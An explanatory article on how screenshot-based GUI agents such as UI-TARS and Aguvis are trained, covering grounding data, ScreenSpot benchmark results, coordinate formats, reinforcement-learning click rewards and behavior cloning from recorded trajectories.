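# GUI agents that work from screenshots: how models such as UI-TARS and Aguvis are trained and what they can reliably do

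## What a screenshot-based GUI agent is and how it takes one step

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the part of a program that people see and use, including its windows, buttons, menus and text boxes. A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through this interface to carry out an instruction, such as exporting an open document as a PDF. A screenshot-based agent receives an image of the screen and no other information from the software. It responds with a single input action, such as a click or a line of typing. An ordinary program performs that action on the machine, takes a new screenshot and passes it to the model. This repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take.

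The agent runs on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Some researchers call it a vision-language-action model because the text it writes amounts to a command. Two openly released systems are good examples. *Aguvis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented an agent that works directly on screen images and needs no closed commercial model. A month later, *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) described a family of three models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, all built on the open model Qwen2-VL.

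### The loop and its formula

The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly every GUI agent with one formula, a ~ π(g, o, m). The model π picks the next action a based on the user's goal g, the current observation o and any memory m it retains. Designs differ mostly in what they keep in memory.

In UI-TARS, each step n consists of a screenshot oₙ, a thought tₙ and an action aₙ. The thought is a short piece of text about the state of the task and what to do next, which the model writes before it acts. The model's output at step n follows the probability

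P(tₙ, aₙ | instruction, t₁, a₁, …, (oₙ₋ᵢ, tₙ₋ᵢ, aₙ₋ᵢ) for i = 1 to N, oₙ)

Everything to the right of the bar is input: the instruction, the thoughts and actions from all earlier steps, the screenshots from only the last N steps, and the current screen. The model generates the thought before the action, so the probability splits into P(tₙ | input) × P(aₙ | input, tₙ). Because the action depends on both the screen and the thought, a mistaken thought can lead to a wrong click even when the right button is visible.

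Qin and colleagues set N to 5 in their experiments. This may mean six screenshots, because their text describes keeping the last N observations, while the printed formula has N earlier screenshots plus the current one. They limited the number because a model takes its input in units called tokens, and UI-TARS had a budget of roughly 32,000 of them. *ReVision* (Abaskohi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, each screenshot has 2,769 image patches, each of which becomes a token, and a task takes 16.9 steps on average. At that rate, 17 screenshots take about 47,000 tokens, well over the budget, while six take about 16,600. Text takes far fewer tokens. Bai and colleagues mention one agent whose actions take 10 or 20 tokens each. Memory is another constraint, and their survey cites a measurement in which five screenshots could need more than 80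 gigabytes on the graphics processor.

Consecutive screenshots also repeat much of the same content. Abaskohi and colleagues found that 56 percent of the patches in an OSWorld screenshot had not changed since the previous step. The average across eight datasets was 45 percent. Giving existing models more past screenshots brought only marginal gains in their tests. When they trained a model on histories without the duplicate patches, performance kept rising as they added images, which suggests that older screenshots contain useful information but the repetition makes it harder for models to use.

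Once a screenshot is dropped from the input, the model can't look at it again. If a price appeared at step 2 and the agent needs it at step 12, one of its thoughts or typed strings must already contain the number. *OSReward* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of how much this text matters. It tested models that judge finished attempts rather than act, and found that removing the thoughts and actions from their input lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points.

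Five is a workable setting, but not necessarily the best one. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test on professional engineering software, compared histories of 5, 10 and 15 turns and found that the best length depended on the model. For Kimi K3, going from 10 to 15 turns raised the cost by about half and lowered the score. *WebFovea* (2026), an agent for live websites, still uses a window of five screenshots with the full text history. According to ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), its newer agent keeps recent steps in full but replaces older episodes with compressed summaries, so the early text is no longer kept word for word.

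### The list of permitted actions

The model has to choose each action from an action space, a fixed list of commands that the surrounding program can execute. Qin and colleagues gave UI-TARS one list shared by all devices, plus a few extra commands for each platform.

| Platform | Actions |
|---|---|
| All | Click(x, y), Type(content), Scroll(x, y, direction), Drag(x1, y1, x2, y2), Wait(), CallUser(), Finished() |
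| Desktop only | Hotkey(key), LeftDouble(x, y), RightSingle(x, y) |
| Mobile only | LongPress(x, y), PressBack(), PressHome(), PressEnter() |

A click on Windows and a tap on a phone are the same command, Click, so that practice on one platform can help on another. The *Aguvis* project page describes a similar arrangement, a common action space with a plugin system.

In the table, Finished() ends the loop by declaring the task complete, and CallUser() interrupts it to ask a person to step in, for instance to log in. Nothing in the loop checks that the task is complete when the model calls Finished(). The list also has no command for giving up, whereas *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop, lets agents return WAIT, FAIL or DONE. A UI-TARS model that cannot do a task must therefore call the user, wrongly declare success or keep trying until it runs out of steps. UI-TARS-2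 adds terminal commands and calls to external tools.

### One step in numbers

Suppose the instruction is to fill in and send a web form, and every field is complete. A red button labelled Submit is near the top right corner of the screen, which measures 1920 by 1080 pixels. The model receives the instruction, the text of its earlier steps, and the recent and current screenshots. It writes a thought saying roughly that the form is complete and should be submitted next. Then it writes Click(0.93, 0.08).

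These are normalized coordinates, fractions of the screen's width and height measured from the top left corner. The program that runs the agent converts them:

x = 0.93 × 1920 = 1785.6, or about 1786

y = 0.08 × 1080 = 86.4, or about 86

The agent clicks at pixel (1786, 86), takes a new screenshot and starts step n + 1. If the new screen shows a confirmation, the model can answer Finished(). If it shows an error message about a missing postcode, the model has to address the error in its next thought.

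Normalized coordinates let one model work on screens of any size. On a phone display of 1080 by 2400 pixels, the same pair lands at (1004, 192), still near the top right. With only two decimals, though, the smallest possible change moves the click by 19 pixels across or 11 down on the desktop screen, and Qin and colleagues point out that many icons on such a screen measure only about 10 by 10 pixels. A finer grid solves this. The instructions for the model in Alibaba Cloud's *GUI-Plus* documentation define the screen as 1000 by 1000 whatever its true size, so the Submit button would be at (930, 80) and one unit would be about two pixels wide on the desktop.

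Other systems use actual pixel coordinates, so the program must track which image they refer to. *WebFovea* caps its screenshots at 1440 by 810 and has a separate component for aligning coordinate spaces. The button is at (1339, 65) in an image of that size. A program that sent those coordinates unchanged to the full screen would click almost 450 pixels too far left, even though they were correct for the smaller image.

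The loop also relies on the screen staying still while the model computes. Chen and Wang (2026) tested this in *One Step, Four Clocks* with tasks such as clicking a moving balloon. In one example, the model chose the right spot for the screenshot it had, but the click landed 84 pixels from the balloon. At the higher speeds, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model never hit the balloon. When a controller updated the pending click to the balloon's latest position, the model hit it every time, with no change in its response time. The same kind of update raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a successor to the original UI-TARS, from 0 to 69 percent. The Wait() action helps when a page loads slowly, but not when a target is moving.

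### What came before

Software that operates other software is much older than language models. Companies have long used robotic process automation, in which people write a rule for each step of a routine. It works well for repetitive tasks but fails when the routine changes, until someone rewrites the rules.

The first agents built on language models could not take images, so developers gave them text. On the web, this was the page's HTML code or the tree of elements (the DOM) that a browser builds from it. Elsewhere, it was often the accessibility tree, a structured list of controls and their labels that exists mainly for screen readers and similar aids. The agent named an element from the text, and the program clicked it. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) describes the later shift to hybrid agents, which combined such text with screenshots, and then to agents that use screenshots alone.

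The number of models doing the work also changed. In a modular framework, a general model such as GPT-4o decides in words what to do next ("click the Submit button"), and a separate model finds the place on the screen. Turning a description of an element into coordinates is called grounding. The split made sense because general models of that time were much better at planning than at locating elements. According to the model card for ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2B-SFT*, GPT-4o completed 5.0 percent of OSWorld tasks alone and 14.8 percent with Aguvis-7B locating elements. Aguvis-72B completed 10.3 percent doing both jobs itself.

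UI-TARS is a native agent model, in which one trained network perceives, reasons, locates screen elements and acts. Qin and colleagues argue that frameworks, which connect separate modules with prompts and code, are fragile because developers must rewrite the prompts and code whenever the tasks or interfaces change, and an error in any module can derail the rest. Frameworks also rarely learn from experience, because new attempts do not change the underlying model. Qin and colleagues admit, however, that training data is harder to collect for a native model. A framework's developers can fairly easily collect separate data for each module, whereas a native model needs records of whole tasks that combine perception, reasoning and action, and hardly anyone had kept such records.

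The distinction between specialist agents and general models has since become less clear. *GUIGuard-Bench* lists OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use among systems that work from visual input alone. In June 2026, Google added computer use for browsers, mobile apps and desktops to its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash (Abdullahi, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation*, 2026).

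### Why pixels alone, and at what price

The best argument for using screenshots is that they are available for every program with an interface. *OS-Omni* (2026), a multi-platform benchmark, uses only screenshots in its main experiments for this reason, and notes that accessibility data can be incomplete or missing. *Tactile* (2026) adds that this data can also be out of date or misleading, and that custom drawing areas and remote desktops may need visual methods anyway. Reading the underlying code can also require system permissions that an agent does not have.

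The argument that screenshots take fewer tokens than text is weaker. Bai and colleagues report that Aguvis needs 1,196 input tokens per step, while text-based agents need 4,000 to 6,000 and the raw element tree of a web page can reach 800,000. But the same survey describes methods that shrink a page's tree to around a thousand tokens, and a full OSWorld screenshot takes 2,769 patches, more than twice the Aguvis figure. Lowering the resolution is a good way to save money only for some models. In *EngiWorld*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its score at 0.6 times the native resolution and cost about 30 percent less, while Kimi K3 lost much more of its score.

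A screenshot lacks the explicit structure of a text representation such as an element tree. The tree identifies a button exactly, whereas a screenshot-based model has to learn to find it. The tree may also include a button further down the page, which a screenshot-based agent cannot select until it scrolls there and looks again, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out. A failed click is also harder to diagnose, because the same model interprets the screen, chooses the action and locates the target.

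Text input is therefore still in use. *DSAgentBench* gives agents both the screenshot and the accessibility tree in its main experiments, citing better grounding as the reason. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared two kinds of text input for web agents and found that stronger models did better with detailed HTML than with the compact accessibility tree, while weaker ones often did worse. The study did not compare text with screenshots, but it suggests that long, messy page code, a common complaint about text input, is less of a problem for strong models than for weak ones.

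### Terms for training and testing

Work on these agents commonly uses three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the desired outputs for a set of example inputs. For a GUI agent, the input might be a screenshot with the task history, and the output the action a person took next. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares a better and a worse output for the same situation and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, usually for completing the task. The original UI-TARS went through a long round of further pre-training, then SFT, then DPO, and UI-TARS-2 added RL.

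Agents are tested on offline or online benchmarks. An offline benchmark gives the model a recorded screen and history and compares its next action with the recorded one, without running any software. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they commonly count an action as correct only if both its type and its details match the record. An agent that opens a menu with a keyboard shortcut therefore gets no credit if the recorded person clicked. An online benchmark runs the real software, lets the agent act until it stops or reaches its step limit, and checks whether the machine ended up in the required state.

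An agent's single-step accuracy and its task completion rate can differ widely. An agent that gets 90 percent of single steps right would complete a 15-step task only about 21 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 15) if its errors were independent and it could never recover from one. The true figure can be higher because real agents sometimes recover and their errors tend to cluster on hard screens.

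## Training the model to read a screen and find where to click

General vision-language models have been much better at answering questions about a screenshot than at clicking on it. Qwen2-VL-7B, the open model UI-TARS-7B is built on, scored about 85 out of 100 on a test of questions about phone screens, according to Qin and colleagues. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model is given descriptions of elements in professional software and has to click on them, it hit the target 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-4o.

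Screens are difficult images for a model to read. One screen can hold hundreds of elements, and the model has to recognize each one and work out how they relate. Many are tiny. If the model divides a 1920 by 1080 screen into 2,769 patches, as on OSWorld, each patch covers about 27 by 27 pixels, and a 10 by 10 pixel icon fills less than a seventh of one. Screenshots are also scarce compared with ordinary pictures, so a general model has been trained on relatively few of them.

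Developers add two kinds of training, one that teaches the model to describe what is on a screen and one that teaches it to give the coordinates of an element from its description.

### Five exercises in reading a screen

For UI-TARS, Qin and colleagues collected screenshots from websites, apps and operating systems. Automated crawlers gathered some of them, and people helped reach pages that appear only after several clicks. Parsing tools recorded each element's type, text, depth in the page structure and bounding box (the rectangle that encloses it). The team built five kinds of exercise from these records, using a vision-language model to write much of the text.

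In element description, the model receives a screenshot and has to list every visible element with its type, appearance, position relative to its neighbors, and function. For the Submit button in the earlier example, a good entry would be "a red button with a white label, near the top right corner, that sends the form."

In dense captioning, the model must write one long description of the entire interface, including its layout. The team created the target descriptions for training by merging the descriptions of all the elements on a screen. They wrote separate captions for embedded pictures, which often have little metadata.

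In state transition captioning, the model has to describe what changed between two consecutive screenshots and decide whether a click or keystroke occurred. Some pairs show only an animation, a refresh or a background update, so the model can't assume that an action caused every change. An agent needs this skill to notice whether its last click had any effect.

In the fourth exercise, the model answers questions about what an element is, what a picture shows or how two parts of the screen relate. For the fifth, called set-of-mark, the team drew markers of different shapes, colors and sizes on known elements, then gave the model tasks such as describing the element under a particular marker. This teaches the model to connect a position in the image with the meaning of what is there.

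UI-TARS-7B scored higher than Qwen2-VL-7B on all three reading tests that Qin and colleagues used: 79.7 against 73.3 on VisualWebBench, 93.6 against 81.8 on WebSRC, and 87.7 against 84.9 on ScreenQA-short. The gains reflect the whole training mix, so they don't show how much any one exercise contributed. A larger model did not always do better, since UI-TARS-72B scored 89.3 on WebSRC, below the 7B model.

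### Turning boxes into coordinates

The same records supply the grounding data. Qin and colleagues average the corners of each bounding box to get its center, then divide by the screen's width and height. Suppose the Submit button's box runs from (1740, 65) to (1832, 108) on the 1920 by 1080 screen:

center = ((1740 + 1832) / 2, (65 + 108) / 2) = (1786, 86.5)

normalized = (1786 / 1920, 86.5 / 1080) ≈ (0.93, 0.08)

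A training example consists of a screenshot, a description such as "red button in the top-right corner labeled Submit", and the coordinates to click, such as (0.93, 0.08). No person has to demonstrate a task, so this data is easy to produce in bulk.

Qin and colleagues list 14.8 million elements from the web, 2.5 million from mobile devices and 1.1 million from desktops. These figures appear to cover only open datasets, because the table omits the count for their own collection. About 80 percent of the listed elements come from web pages, where researchers can get each element's text and position from the page code with almost no extra work. Desktop software, which has many of the hardest screens, accounts for 6 percent.

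The labels are also sparse. The open datasets have on average 6.7 labelled elements per web image, 4.6 per mobile image and 6.2 per desktop image, although a screen may contain hundreds. *OS-ATLAS* (2024), one of the collections used to train UI-TARS, has a similar ratio, with more than 13 million elements on 2.3 million screenshots.

### The first stage of Aguvis, and packing several questions together

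Xu and colleagues train Aguvis in two stages. The first teaches only grounding, and the second adds planning and reasoning. This order lets the model train on many single screenshots before the scarcer records of complete tasks. The published data for the first stage, XLang NLP Lab's *aguvis-stage1*, includes material from existing collections such as SeeClick, GUIEnv and OmniACT. The GUIEnv images take up 5.86 gigabytes, and the accompanying text file takes up 91 megabytes.

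Images also account for most of the computation. If a screenshot has seven labelled elements and each becomes a separate example, the model has to process the same image seven times. At 2,769 patches per image, that makes about 19,400 image tokens. Packing avoids the repetition by placing the screenshot once at the start of a conversation, followed by each description and its coordinates in turn. The whole conversation then uses 2,769 image tokens.

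*Aria-UI* (2024), another grounding model, uses this format for all the questions about one image. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Aguvis, does the same.

Packing can also let the model answer without using the image. Open datasets often contain several differently worded questions about the same element, and when these appear in one conversation, the model can copy the coordinates from an earlier answer. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reports that this copying reduced the training error on the later questions almost to zero. Its developers fixed the problem by keeping at most one question for each target location on a screenshot, and grounding then improved steadily. They also gave the click-only exercises a different prompt from the full agent's, so that the agent would not lose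 its ability to perform other actions.

### How the ScreenSpot tests work

Research on grounding relies mainly on three related tests. Each test item has a screenshot, a short instruction and a box around the correct element that the model can't see. The model answers with a point on the screen, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box.

ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens, with targets divided into text and icons or other widgets. ScreenSpot-v2 keeps this format but corrects labelling errors, and most of its screenshots are smaller than 2560 by 1440 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro covers 23 professional applications on three operating systems, with screenshots as large as 5120 by 2880. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) reports that it has 1,581 items, while *GUI-Libra* gives 1,555.

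Qin and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 84.4 | – | – |
| Aguvis-72B | 89.2 | – | – |
| UI-TARS-2B | 82.3 | 84.7 | 27.7 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 89.5 | 91.6 | 35.7 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 88.4 | 90.3 | 38.1 |

Their comparison also includes Aguvis-G-7B, which appears to be Aguvis after the grounding stage alone. It scored 81.8 on ScreenSpot, against 55.3 for Qwen2-VL, the model Aguvis starts from. If that reading of the name is right, the grounding stage produced about nine tenths of the total improvement. The change was largest on web pages, where accuracy rose from 35.2 to 85.7 percent for text and from 25.7 to 74.8 percent for icons.

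Strong models soon scored about the same on the two older tests. UI-TARS-72B has ten times as many parameters as UI-TARS-7B but scored slightly lower on both. The larger model did better only on ScreenSpot-Pro, and it still missed most targets overall, finding 50.9 percent of the text targets and 17.5 percent of the icons. Qin and colleagues also found that giving the model larger images raised ScreenSpot-Pro scores significantly, so some of the difficulty came from detail lost when the program shrinks the screenshot.

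### Making up interfaces to fill the gaps

Page code provides many labelled links and buttons, but few examples of dragging a slider, selecting a spreadsheet cell or placing the cursor between two letters. To address this, Xie and colleagues built Jedi, a dataset of 4 million synthetic examples, and trained a family of models on it. They built the data separately for icons, components and whole layouts.

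The icons came from software repositories, websites, and the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software, and a language model wrote a description of each one. The components began as example code from libraries that web developers use. A language model adapted this code to a concrete purpose, such as a slider that controls an air conditioner. When a browser framework displays the code, the exact position of every part is known. Real web pages, spreadsheets and slides provided examples of actions that the libraries rarely cover. The layouts came from templates on the design platform Figma and from screenshots taken while agents attempted tasks.

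Each element can be used to train the model either to find the place an instruction refers to or to describe the contents of a given box. Xie and colleagues also used UI-TARS-72B to clean older open datasets, keeping only the items where its answer matched the label.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the resulting data. The 7-billion-parameter version took about 30 hours to train on 64 GPUs. Its ScreenSpot-v2 score rose from 88.8 to 91.7, and its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 27.6 to 39.5, slightly above UI-TARS-72B. Its icon accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 7.6 to 18.2 percent. Performance was still rising when they had used all the data. Mixing icons, components and layouts gave steadier gains than adding more of a single type.

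Xie and colleagues consider the extreme resolutions in ScreenSpot-Pro unnatural, so they built another test, OSWorld-G. It has 564 items on screens of ordinary size, including sliders, text selection and 54 instructions that are impossible to follow because the element is not on the screen. Jedi-7B scored 54.1 percent, up from 31.4 for the same model before their training. UI-TARS-7B scored 47.5 and Aguvis-7B 38.7. This result is less convincing than the one on ScreenSpot-Pro, because both the test and part of Jedi's training data use screenshots from agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks. Some of the gain may come from having trained on similar screens.

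To train models to refuse impossible instructions, Xie and colleagues created over 2.6 million examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. Jedi-7B still refused only 4 of the 54 impossible instructions (7.4 percent), and the UI-TARS models refused none. An agent built on such a model will click somewhere even when the button it needs does not exist.

### Rewarding any click that lands inside the box

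SFT on box centers treats one pair of coordinates as the right answer, even though a person can click anywhere on a button. The target for the Submit button is (0.93, 0.08). An answer of (0.94, 0.08) would land 19 pixels further right, still well inside the button, but SFT would push the model away from it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GTA1* that this mismatch is one reason models trained with SFT do badly on complex, high-resolution screens.

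They use RL instead, with single clicks as the attempts. RL on whole tasks in running software is a separate and much larger undertaking. For each screenshot and instruction, the model produces N pairs of coordinates. A pair earns a reward of 1 if it falls inside the box and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then compares each reward rₙ with the rest of the group:

Aₙ = (rₙ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

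Suppose a model being trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes eight attempts at a click, and two hit the target. If a hit scores 1 and a miss scores 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each hit an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how strongly each update can favor the change.

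The method has trouble when all eight attempts miss, because every reward then equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is most likely with very small icons. But Yang and colleagues initialized their models from existing GUI models, including UI-TARS, which could already hit many targets.

A reward based on boxes needs accurate boxes, and recorded ones can be off because of animations or slow rendering. Yang and colleagues therefore run a separate detector, OmniParser, on each screenshot and compare its boxes with the recorded one by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They discard the example if no detected box reaches 0.3. This filter is lenient, since a box shifted sideways by half its width still scores 0.33 and stays in the data.

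Results in the 2025 version of *GTA1* support the simple reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it alone scored 50.1 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro. Adding a reward for writing out a thought before the answer lowered the score to 46.9, and adding one for predicting the full box lowered it to 42.2. On ScreenSpot-v2, the model with written thoughts scored slightly higher than the one trained with the simple reward alone, 93.2 against 92.4, so the case against written thoughts is weaker on ordinary screens.

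The largest model, GTA1-32B, reached 63.6 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro and 95.2 percent on ScreenSpot-v2. It scored zero on the impossible items in OSWorld-G, because every training example has a target box and the model is never rewarded for declining to click.

### Looking twice

Enlarging part of the screen can also help the model find small targets. The model first picks a region likely to contain the target. The program then crops that region from the original screenshot, enlarges it and runs the model again on the enlarged image to get coordinates.

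For example, a 30-pixel icon on a 5120 by 2880 screen shrinks to about 11 pixels if the program reduces the image to 1920 by 1080. If the program instead cuts out a region of 1280 by 720 and enlarges it to 1920 by 1080, the icon is 45 pixels wide. The answer then has to be converted back. If the crop's top left corner is at (3000, 400) and the model answers (0.50, 0.25), the click goes to:

x = 3000 + 0.50 × 1280 = 3640

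y = 400 + 0.25 × 720 = 580

Searching the screenshot for the relevant region can help a great deal without any further training. OS-Atlas-7B scores 18.9 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro when it answers in one go. *MHVF* (2026) lists published results of 31.0 to 49.7 percent for the same model with various search methods. *DRS-GUI* (2026), which uses a similar search, improved both general models and specialized grounding models.

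In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), a method that chooses screen regions by their meaning raised scores from 54.8 to 68.7 percent for Qwen3-VL, from 27.3 to 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 42.1 to 58.2 percent for a UI-TARS model. With Qwen3-VL, icon accuracy rose from 14.1 to 40.6 percent in computer-aided design (CAD) software and from 35.8 to 67.9 percent in office software. The same models could evidently find many more icons once they were given a detailed enough view of the right part of the screen.

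Each zoom adds another run of the model at every click of a task. One system in the *MHVF* list passes each question through three models in turn to reach 68.4 percent. A wrong first guess is also hard to correct, because the zoomed image may not contain the target. Some developers instead train the model itself to zoom. *GUI-Eyes* (2026) used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter model to examine the screen with visual tools, and it scored 88.4 percent on ScreenSpot-v2, still below UI-TARS-7B.

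### The best scores in 2026

The highest ScreenSpot-Pro result in the *MHVF* list, from October 2026, is 87.9 percent, achieved by GUI-Lens, which combines OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping. Two systems built on models with 8 billion parameters reach 80.9 and 80.1 percent. In January 2025, the best result was UI-TARS-72B's 38.1 percent. Each project reported its result under its own conditions, so small differences between entries mean little. Some methods, including the one in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, adapt the model to the test's own screenshots and instructions, though without using the answers.

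Much of the progress now comes from the general model itself. In *BiGrounder* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scores 65.2 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro before the project's additional grounding training and 65.7 percent after it. A better way of generating coordinates can still make a larger difference. *GroundAnything* (2026), which generates them in parallel, scored 75.96 percent, while its conventional counterpart, which generates them one token at a time, scored 65.34 percent.

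Scores on ScreenSpot-v2 have little room left to improve. *GroundAnything* reached 95.6 percent, only 0.4 points higher than GTA1-32B had scored a year earlier. On the original ScreenSpot, the region-choosing method with Qwen3-VL reached 91.1 percent.

### Whether icons have caught up with text

The average hides a persistent weakness, so the table gives ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy (%) separately for text and then icons. The last column comes from *POINTS-GUI-G*, a grounding model from February 2026.

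| Type of software | UI-TARS-72B | GTA1-32B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 18.8 / 12.5 | 70.1 / 31.3 | 46.7 / 28.1 |
| Development | 63.0 / 17.3 | 83.1 / 37.9 | 76.0 / 44.8 |
| Creative | 57.1 / 15.4 | 72.2 / 25.9 | 66.2 / 33.6 |
| Scientific | 64.6 / 20.9 | 84.7 / 39.1 | 81.3 / 48.2 |
| Office | 63.3 / 26.4 | 89.3 / 64.2 | 88.7 / 62.3 |
| Operating system | 42.1 / 15.7 | 76.6 / 51.7 | 72.0 / 43.8 |

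In every row, accuracy is lower on icons than on text. Between UI-TARS-72B and GTA1-32B, overall icon accuracy more than doubled, from 17.5 to 38.9 percent. Text accuracy rose by more points, from 50.9 to 78.9 percent, so the gap grew from 33 to 40 points. POINTS-GUI-G-8B has smaller gaps than GTA1-32B in most fields, but its gaps still range from 19 to 33 points.

The *MHVF* list gives only an overall score, 87.9, for GUI-Lens, the best system of 2026, but that is enough to calculate a rough minimum for its icon accuracy. The UI-TARS-72B figures imply that about 62 percent of the test's targets are text and 38 percent are icons. To reach 87.9, GUI-Lens would need to find about 68 percent of the icons if it found every text target, or about 76 percent if it found 95 percent of the text. Icon accuracy has therefore improved greatly since UI-TARS. The published splits still show a wide gap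 between text and icon accuracy, and the gap for GUI-Lens could be anywhere from zero to about 32 points.

Size and sharpness explain only part of the difference between text and icon targets. A text target often contains the words of the instruction, while an icon has to be matched to the instruction by its meaning. Xie and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting the instructions in OSWorld-G while keeping the screenshots the same. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Accuracy rose from 54.1 to 63.8 percent for Jedi-7B and from 40.6 to 57.8 percent for OpenAI's Operator. Many of their errors therefore came from failing to work out which element the original instruction referred to. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model earlier in the process could supply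 these more precise descriptions.

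## Learning sequences of actions from recorded demonstrations

A model that can find the Submit button still has to learn when to click it. The usual method is behavior cloning, which trains the model to do what a person did in the same situation. Behavior cloning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and requires trajectories, which are full records of task attempts. Each trajectory contains the instruction, followed by the screenshots and actions in order.

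### What one training example contains

The training program usually splits a recorded trajectory into steps, so a 15-step recording becomes 15 examples with the same instruction. Each example's input is the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screenshot. The target output is the person's next action, often preceded by a short written thought.

Hugging Face's *Smol2Operator* (2025), a public recipe for training a small agent on the Aguvis data, includes a training example. The instruction is to find what information a website has about the career of the artist Judith Lauand, and the list of previous actions is empty. The target output is a sentence about clicking the link with Lauand's name, followed by the action `click(x=0.41, y=0.178)`.

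The model reads the whole example, but only the answer counts toward the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Hugging Face masks everything else, so the model gets no practice at writing instructions or repeating earlier actions. For an answer of K tokens, y₁ to y_K, the loss is:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | input) + log p(y₂ | input, y₁) + … + log p(y_K | input, y₁, …, y_K₋₁)]

A recorded token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model assigned it 0.1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded tokens more probable.

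The training loss also includes the thought, which is usually longer than the action. In one version of the Aguvis data, thoughts average 85 tokens per step, according to *GUI-Libra*. If the action takes 25 tokens, the thought accounts for 77 percent of the tokens in the loss, although only the action is executed. *GUI-Libra* therefore gives more weight to action and coordinate tokens. A weight of 4, for example, would reduce the thought's share of the total weight to 46 percent. *GUI-Libra* also trains on copies of the steps without thoughts.

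### Putting recordings into one format

Public collections of recordings use different names for the same actions. Many desktop recordings use the commands of PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard, while phone recordings have their own. Hugging Face wrote a program that reads each command, identifies its parts and rewrites it in a common format:

| Original command | Common format |
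|---|---|
| mobile.home() | navigate_home() |
| mobile.long_press(x=0.799, y=0.911) | long_press(x=0.799, y=0.911) |
| mobile.terminate(status='success') | final_answer('success') |
| pyautogui.click(x=0.8102, y=0.9463) | click(x=0.8102, y=0.9463) |
| pyautogui.hotkey(keys=['ctrl', 'c']) | press(keys=['ctrl', 'c']) |
| pyautogui.write(message='bread buns') | type(text='bread buns') |

The choice of coordinates can greatly affect a model's performance. Hugging Face trained a 2.2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 examples with each of two coordinate systems. The model scored 33.7 percent on ScreenSpot-v2 with normalized coordinates and 4.3 percent with pixel coordinates. The better choice may still depend on which system the base model learned first.

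Some recordings don't fit a common format. *GUI-Libra* removed steps that combined several actions in ways its list of actions could not express, and it also removed trajectories shorter than 3 steps or longer than 50. A common format also doesn't balance the data. In *GUI-Libra*'s final set of 81,000 steps, about 60 percent of the actions are clicks and only 14.3 percent of the steps come from the web. Long presses are rare, so the model has few chances to learn them.

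*CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that stores demonstrations once and converts them into each model's own training format, with converters for 14 model families. The same recordings can then train models that use different action lists.

### The trajectories in Aguvis's second stage

After the grounding stage, Aguvis trains on about 35,000 trajectories with 300,000 steps in total, or between eight and nine steps each. *GUI-Libra*, which reuses this collection, lists seven public sources. Five of them are phone datasets, for which *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) gives these sizes:

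| Dataset | Demonstrations | Apps or websites | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITW | 715,142 | 357+ | 6.5 |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 | 833 | 5.5 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 8,334 | 212 | 15.3 |
| AMEX | 3,046 | 192 | 12.8 |
| AITZ | 2,504 | 70+ | 7.5 |

The other two, GUIAct and Multimodal-Mind2Web, supply only about 2,500 and 1,000 recorded web trajectories, respectively. AITW is about twenty times the size of the whole Aguvis collection, so Aguvis can include only a small part of it.

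Xu and colleagues label the collection as covering computers, phones and desktops, but none of its seven sources is a set of desktop software recordings. The original recordings also had little or no written reasoning, so the team used GPT-4o to add a thought to each step.

Training on these trajectories can also improve grounding. Hugging Face's small model rose from 41.3 to 61.7 percent on ScreenSpot-v2 after the second stage. Hugging Face credits the written reasoning for this gain, but the second stage also gave the model many more screens and clicks to learn from. It's hard to know how much the reasoning helped without also training the model on the same trajectories with the thoughts removed.

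### The three phases of UI-TARS training

Qin and colleagues used the same seven public sources for UI-TARS, from which they list 145,000 phone trajectories averaging 9.6 steps and 6,400 web trajectories averaging 7.1. These contain about 1.4 million steps in total, nearly five times as many as in Aguvis.

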